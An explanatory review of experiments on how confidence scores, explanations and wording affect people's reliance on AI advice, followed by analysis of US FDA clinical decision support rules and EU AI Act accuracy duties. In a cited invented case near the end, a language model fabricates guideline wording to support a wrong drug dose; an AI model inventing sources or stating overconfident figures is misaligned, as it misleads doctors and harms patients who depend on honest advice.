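Even an accurate confidence score helps only if people make better decisions with it. Experiments test this by measuring trust, reliance and decision accuracy. Trust is how much people believe the system, usually measured by asking them. Reliance is how often they follow its recommendations, and overreliance is following wrong ones. Decision accuracy is how often the final decision is right.

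Less overreliance doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose an AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases, people follow its right advice at a rate *F*, and they find the right answer themselves at a rate *C* when it is wrong. Their accuracy is then *aF* + (1 − *a*)*C*. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who always follows it is also right 80% of the time. Someone who corrects half of its errors but follows only 85% of its right advice is right 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50%, or 78% of the time.

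### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Ning Wang and four co-authors argue that medical software should tell physicians how well it did on past cases like the current one. They base this on an experiment with 272 people. They report that showing the AI's performance on similar cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

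For the experiment in the original paper, *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants saw census details of Californians and guessed whether each earned more than $80,000. The researchers chose this task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it requires no expertise.

The AI was a statistical classifier that was right 80% of the time. Participants made 10 practice guesses and 40 paid ones, and learned after each whether they had been right. One group had no AI, and four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one further piece of information. A participant might see that the AI had been right for 82.5% of similar individuals. To find similar individuals, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the classifier would make mistakes, then used the tree's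 branches to group people.

The last three columns compare each group's odds of following the AI with those of the group that saw only the AI's answer. "High score" means the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both above 80%.

| What participants saw | Correct guesses | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice with a low score | Odds of following wrong advice with a high score |
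|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

The groups shown confidence scores or similar-case accuracy both did significantly better than the group without AI, by between one and two correct guesses in 40. Confidence scores therefore worked at least as well as the information that the 2026 article recommends, though its abstract doesn't mention this. Showing overall accuracy made no significant difference, but with about 50 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5.

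Most of the benefit came from people following correct advice more often. When the AI was wrong, a low score made people more likely to reject its answer and a high score made them more likely to accept it. Behzad and colleagues selected the errors so that half had low scores and half had high scores, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the AI was wrong but confident, similar-case information made people more likely to follow the error than seeing the answer alone did, although the 2026 article calls this information especially valuable in such cases. The increase was smaller than with confidence scores, but that difference could be due to chance.

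The extra information changed how much people relied on the AI and slightly changed accuracy. It did not significantly change how much people said they trusted or understood the AI, so a survey of users would not have detected these effects.

Badly calibrated confidence scores can do harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident. People accepted too much wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected too much correct advice from the underconfident one, and they performed worse in both cases.

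Stating overall accuracy can help when people expect too much of the AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying. When they had a poor AI adviser and didn't know its quality, they did worse than they could have done alone, but they recovered once they knew how poor it was. Behzad's participants had less to learn from the stated accuracy of 80%, because they had already seen the AI's results in practice and were about as accurate themselves.

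Even sensible reliance on an AI may not improve decisions. Suppose an AI is right on 76 of the 80 cases where its confidence is high and on 10 of the 20 where it is low. A doctor who decides the 20 low-confidence cases herself raises the total correct from 86 to 91 if she gets 15 of them right, but leaves it at 86 if she gets only 10 right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes a disappointing result by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) to people struggling with the same cases as the AI.

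### Explanations for puzzles and for arguments

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with probabilities in three experiments on university students. The first two used Raven-style puzzles, in which a person works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes.

In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then fell to 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

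The second experiment gave 100 students ten puzzles each, with 20 students per format. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. A third experiment gave 80 students verbal logic questions from a law-school entrance test, with the same mix of right and wrong advice.

| Task and what students saw with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
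|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students corrected 13 of 80 errors with explanations and 30 of 80 with probabilities. In the August 2026 revision, the differences in error correction across the four AI formats were not statistically significant (p = .055), and the paper treats the gap as purely descriptive. Readers of the first version, which appeared in April, may have concluded that explanations make errors harder to notice and probabilities make them easier to notice, but the revision leaves this only as a possibility.

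A result of .055 is so close to the usual cut-off of .05 that it hardly counts against the idea either. The design is a bigger problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave one group answers and explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving network gave the other answers and probabilities. The researchers also chose each group's puzzles separately to equalise the number of AI errors, so the two groups of students weren't trying to catch the same mistakes. Claude's errors may have been harder to spot, with or without an explanation.

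The format hardly affected final accuracy on the puzzles. Students got 24.6% right without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, depending on the format. No format did significantly better than the answer alone.

On the logic questions, explanations from ChatGPT-5 helped a great deal. Students who saw them were right 72.5% of the time, significantly more than in any other group, and were the only ones to beat the AI's own 60%. They followed more of its right advice and corrected more of its errors, though they still missed over half of those. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one set may be a copying mistake.)

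Cohen and colleagues suggest that the contrast may arise partly because a verbal argument is easier to check against a verbal question than against a grid of shapes. Another reason may be that the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, which helps readers compare them. The probabilities on the logic questions were stated confidence, which was often very high even for wrong answers, so they gave little warning of errors. Because the models, explanations and tasks all differed between the experiments, the results can't separate their effects.

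Students' trust ratings did not differ significantly between formats on either task, even though accuracy on the logic questions ranged from 47.0% to 72.5%.

The students would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles correctly, instead of 60.5%, if they had followed a simple rule based on the AI's probabilities. The rule was to accept the AI's answer when its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise to keep their own. The improvement came from accepting 95% of the AI's correct advice, as the rule corrected slightly fewer errors than the students did. Cohen and colleagues set the threshold before looking at the students' performance, but they calculated the result from existing answers and did not test the rule on new people.

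### What readers infer from the wording

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared those judgements with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. Without seeing that internal confidence, 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

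When given ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates were less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper calls these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

The choice of questions probably enlarged the overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of internal confidence fairly evenly, so many of the answers were doubtful, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A person with a reasonable idea of how accurate chatbots usually are would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

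In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and in three tones, from unsure to sure. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the tone matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. A developer could match tone to confidence in this way without displaying a number, but would need an internal score reliable enough to convey. In an experiment cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without improving accuracy.

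People also attribute confidence to an AI that expresses none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments in which people watched human and AI agents make choices, such as judgements about images, and rated how confident each agent seemed. Participants rated the AI as more confident even when its behaviour was identical to the human's. The effect also appeared with general knowledge questions, but was weaker for recognising emotions. Changing what people believed about the agents' abilities changed the effect, so it seems to come from people expecting computers to be good at such tasks.

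These ratings measure how the AI seems to users, and they don't show that anyone followed worse advice as a result. But they suggest that leaving out a confidence score won't make users neutral, since a doctor who sees no score may assume a high one.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Being able to decline to answer matters for people as well as for models. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined 44% of the time, and those who could ask an AI declined 3%.

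The researchers picked these questions because the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore show what people do with bad advice, but can't show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use.

What they did was abandon right answers as well as "I don't know". In another of the experiments, people without AI and with no money at stake got 28% of the questions right, declined 17% and got the remaining 55% wrong. With AI they got 10% right, declined 1% and got 89% wrong. Their average confidence in their answers was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 without AI. (The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* puts this rise in confidence beside the fall from 44% to 3%, although the figures come from separate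 experiments.)

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that, and people who expect an AI to be right about films have reason to use its answer. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they gained on average by answering whenever their chance of being right was above 50%. Those with access to AI reported 73.5% confidence on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed, although the belief was mistaken. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, saw less downside to guessing when an answer was available, or stopped thinking once they had read a fluent reply.

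People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked the AI less often and got 17% of answers right instead of 10%. When they saw a reminder of the payment before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people without it. The effect of AI was just as strong when its answer appeared automatically, as search summaries do.

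The experiments did not test how people would behave with an AI that is usually right. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes work by Shaw and Nave in which the AI gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. The 359 participants followed its right advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they caught some errors but usually relied on it too much.

### Trials with doctors

Doctors should be better than laypeople at catching an AI's errors in medical cases because they know more about medicine. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and people without medical training diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They saw an AI's answer alone, with a written explanation from a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions.

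Among people without training, explanations strengthened the effect of both good and bad advice. They raised accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other formats did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Explanations also tended to make these participants more confident, whether or not the AI was right.

Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which could help a doctor decide whether to order another test even if her first diagnosis is no better.

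Explanations can increase overreliance and still improve decisions on average. In an experiment with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the average gain was about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. They could still cause serious harm if the cases the AI gets wrong are the dangerous ones.

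The kind of explanation also affects accuracy. In a randomised experiment with 2,020 assessments by radiologists, a language model gave a diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step reasoning, which improved accuracy by 12.2% over working without AI. That figure includes the benefit of seeing the diagnosis itself, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

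Some doctors rely on AI too little. In a survey experiment, 372 Danish primary care physicians assessed written cases of possible urinary infection before and after seeing a test result. The researchers presented the result as either an AI prediction or an equally accurate dipstick urine test. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Warning these doctors about overreliance could make their decisions worse.

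A high confidence score can weaken human checking, even among people who give the AI too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

Adding a doctor does not automatically improve on the AI's results. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Combining the two improved results where people alone did better than the AI, but where the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

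### Making people check

None of these trials gave doctors cited sources to open, so they can't show whether citations help people catch errors. The nearest evidence comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which people answered questions with an AI. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased what the paper calls appropriate switching by 12%. A quotation from a guideline might help similarly, though checking it takes longer than rereading a question.

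The same paper cites earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to engage with the explanation before deciding. Asking doctors to decide first may also help. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu describes what is probably the skin study from *Nature Medicine*. People deferred to the AI more if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and physicians deferred most when a written explanation came with it. Software in an emergency department could ask the doctor for her leading diagnosis before showing its own, which would take her a few seconds per patient.

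## The US rule on software that shows the basis of its advice

In the United States, software that lets a doctor check the basis of its advice can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Companies can sell exempt software without the clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medical device may need.

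The exemption is now part of the U.S. Code. It covers a software function that meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
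4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The last criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the software makes possible, so a developer doesn't have to show that doctors actually review the basis of its advice. The government can withdraw the exemption from a particular function if it finds that using the function is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but it must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments.

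FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance, issued on 29 January, replaced a 6 January version that still contained some outdated wording about urgent decisions. It isn't binding, and developers can make their software reviewable in other ways. But if doctors can't review the basis for the recommendations, the software is a device, so a developer who ignores the guidance takes a risk.

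### What developers should disclose

To meet the criterion on independent review, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

- the purpose of the software, who should use it and for which patients
- the medical information it needs as input, why that information is relevant, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language summary of the general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning
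- a description of the data behind the algorithm, so that a doctor can judge whether it represents her patients and whether the developer kept development and validation data separate
- the results of clinical studies that tested the algorithm or its recommendations
- the relevant facts about the patient and anything that might undermine the advice, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

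FDA's examples show that a short description of the software is not always enough to qualify for the exemption. One hypothetical program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. FDA would treat it as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program uses, gives too little detail about its development and validation data, and doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, is a device because the doctor can't read the full study reports and the program doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for cancer drugs provides the full reports and identifies the best-matching studies, so it can qualify for the exemption.

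### What changed from 2022

The 2022 guidance had critics in Congress, including Senator Bill Cassidy, who complained in 2024 that it departed from the Cures Act (Medmarc, *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*). When FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new version as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. FDA issued it without first asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

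| Subject | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Makes the software a device | No general statement, and FDA won't enforce the device rules for some examples |
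| A time-critical decision | Makes the software a device, because FDA doesn't regard such advice as a mere recommendation | Makes the software a device, mainly because the doctor has too little time to review the basis |
| The description of the algorithm | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, with as much detail as the user needs |

The change on single recommendations is narrower than an exemption. By FDA's own wording, software that gives only one recommendation still fails the criteria, but the agency is choosing not to enforce the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA could reverse this choice. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) nonetheless describes such software as potentially exempt. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA does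 not define "clinically appropriate".

Whether FDA enforces the device rules for a risk score depends on the score's time frame and inputs. FDA won't enforce them for a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will enforce them if the program predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, or uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the time frame at which a prediction becomes acceptable is unclear. They also worry that risk scores could harm patients if developers haven't properly validated them.

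This relief does not extend to urgent advice. FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device function, and the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts fit that description. Software that tells an emergency doctor to start a blood thinner before the scan would also be a device, no matter how clearly it displayed the guideline.

### A drug recommendation at 90%

Suppose a company builds a program on a commercial language model to help family doctors treat high blood pressure. The program reads the patient's diagnosis, age, kidney test results and current medicines, and searches a library of guidelines. It recommends one drug, cites three sources and displays "90% confidence". The doctor has several days to decide.

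The program's inputs are unlikely to make it a device, because FDA treats laboratory results, occasional blood pressure readings and guidelines as medical information. It would be a device if it analysed a continuous stream of readings from a monitor.

Recommending only one drug is more of a problem. Guidelines often give several suitable drugs for high blood pressure, so the company may not be able to argue that only one is clinically appropriate. It could avoid this problem by showing a ranked list of drugs, which FDA accepts as a recommendation.

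To make the advice reviewable, the company would state which doctors and patients the program is for, list the program's inputs, and have it warn the doctor if an input such as the kidney result is missing. The company's summary of the approach might say that a language model searches guidelines and writes a recommendation based on them. FDA names "AI/ML techniques" among the possible methods, but Covington notes that the agency doesn't explain how AI products could meet the criteria.

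Describing the data would be harder, because a company that buys access to a language model may not know what text the developer trained it on. The company could describe its guideline library and its own test cases, but FDA doesn't say whether that would be enough. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI does list limited visibility into other companies' models as a risk.

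Three citations might not be enough either. By the standard of the depression example, the doctor should be able to open the full reports of any studies the program relies on and see which ones best match her patient. A link to an article she can't read would probably not meet that standard.

### Whether 90% has to mean 90%

Neither the exemption nor the guidance mentions calibration or confidence figures, so neither explicitly requires the company to show that recommendations given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The closest provision is FDA's recommendation to describe the results of validation studies, which the company could meet by reporting overall accuracy.

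Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the stated 90% confidence is accurate. Suppose the company tests the program on 300 patients and the recommended drug is right for 210 of them, or 70%. The program stated 90% confidence for 200 of the 300 patients and a lower figure for the other 100. If the drug was right for 180 of the 200 and 30 of the 100, the 90% figure is accurate. If it was right for 150 of the 200 and 60 of the 100, the recommendations made with 90% confidence were right only 75% of the time. The company would report 70% accuracy in both cases.

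The company would also have to decide what the figure refers to. If it is the chance that the drug will control this patient's blood pressure, the program is predicting a response to treatment, which Cooley lists among the features that make software a device. If it is the chance that the guidelines favour this drug, that problem may not arise. A doctor who sees only "90% confidence" can't tell which probability it is, and the two could be very different.

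There is a good argument that the criterion on independent review should cover the figure. A doctor may rely on the 90% when deciding how carefully to check the recommendation, but she can't tell from the cited guidelines whether it is accurate. She needs to know how often past recommendations with that score were right, preferably for patients like hers. FDA could ask for this in the validation results without a change in the law, but it doesn't do so in its guidance. Other laws, such as those against misleading claims, might also apply to a false 90%.

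If the program counted as a device, FDA could examine the figure itself, but the agency is still working out how to evaluate such products. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the August discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions, including some on evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, and FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026. Covington (2026), in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper*, describes the paper's framework as one in which risk depends on how strongly the software directs the user and on the consequences of a wrong output.

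### Arguments for and against the exemption

The argument for the exemption is that a doctor who can check the advice provides a safeguard that a regulator would otherwise have to provide. Doctors look up doses in reference books without FDA reviewing each book, and a program that finds and displays the right page also leaves the decision with them. Requiring approval for every such program would add cost and delay, and could keep simple, useful tools off the market.

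An invented case in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Shiyi Xu, 2026) shows when such checking can work. A language model recommends 5 mg of apixaban, a blood thinner, twice a day for an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. The prescribing information recommends 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. If the software displayed this rule beside the patient's three values, a doctor could spot the mistake in seconds. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software, for kidney disease, includes a similar comparison between the patient's details and the guideline's criteria.

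In Xu's case, however, the model invents guideline wording that supports the higher dose, a hurried doctor accepts it, and the patient has a severe bleed. Xu argues that language models fail the requirement for independent review in three ways. Their written reasons are not the process that produced the answer, their citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and a single confident recommendation hides their uncertainty.

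The first of these objections is the most far-reaching but not the most convincing, because it depends on what "basis" means. A doctor can't review whatever went on inside the model, but she can check the medical grounds for a recommendation without knowing how the model works, just as she can check a colleague's advice against a guideline. FDA's examples mostly treat the medical grounds as the basis, although the mammogram example also requires the developer to show which variables influenced the result. A source that the model cited but did not use can still make its advice look better grounded than it is.

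Xu's point about citations is stronger, because a false or irrelevant source undermines the review under either meaning. Adding a confidence figure might address hidden uncertainty, but it could make matters worse if the figure is too high.

An earlier FDA draft set a clearer standard. It said that the intended user should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software (*Genetic database software as medical devices*, 2018). A developer could test this by giving doctors the patient's details and the cited sources, but not the recommendation, and seeing which drug they choose. If most chose a different drug from the one the software recommended, the displayed basis would not be enough to justify the advice.

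Some people doubt that doctors need to see the basis for software's advice, arguing that doctors already use MRI scans without being able to explain how the scanner works (*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, 2025). But an MRI scanner is a regulated device, so the comparison supports testing opaque software thoroughly rather than exempting it from regulation.

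Doctors may also not read the basis for the advice. FDA acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and considers it when deciding whether a doctor can review the advice independently. Cooley criticises the agency for supporting this concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. More recent experiments give better evidence of overreliance, though doctors have been harder to mislead than laypeople. FDA's approach addresses the most obvious case, when the doctor has no time to read, but doesn't require developers of less urgent software to measure whether doctors open the sources or catch errors by reading them.

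### Accuracy duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act regulates accuracy more directly. Its rules for high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, apply whether or not a doctor can review the basis of the advice. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that state its accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and so that it helps its overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

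These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The second group includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so the blood pressure program would probably have until August 2028. The amending law also contains a new relief mechanism for particular sectors, described in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. This mechanism could affect how the duties apply to medical devices.

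Under these articles, the company would have to declare the program's accuracy and the measures it used, but they don't mention calibration. Unless regulators or technical standards require more, the company might comply by declaring that the program is right 70% of the time, without showing how often it is right when it gives a confidence score of 90%.
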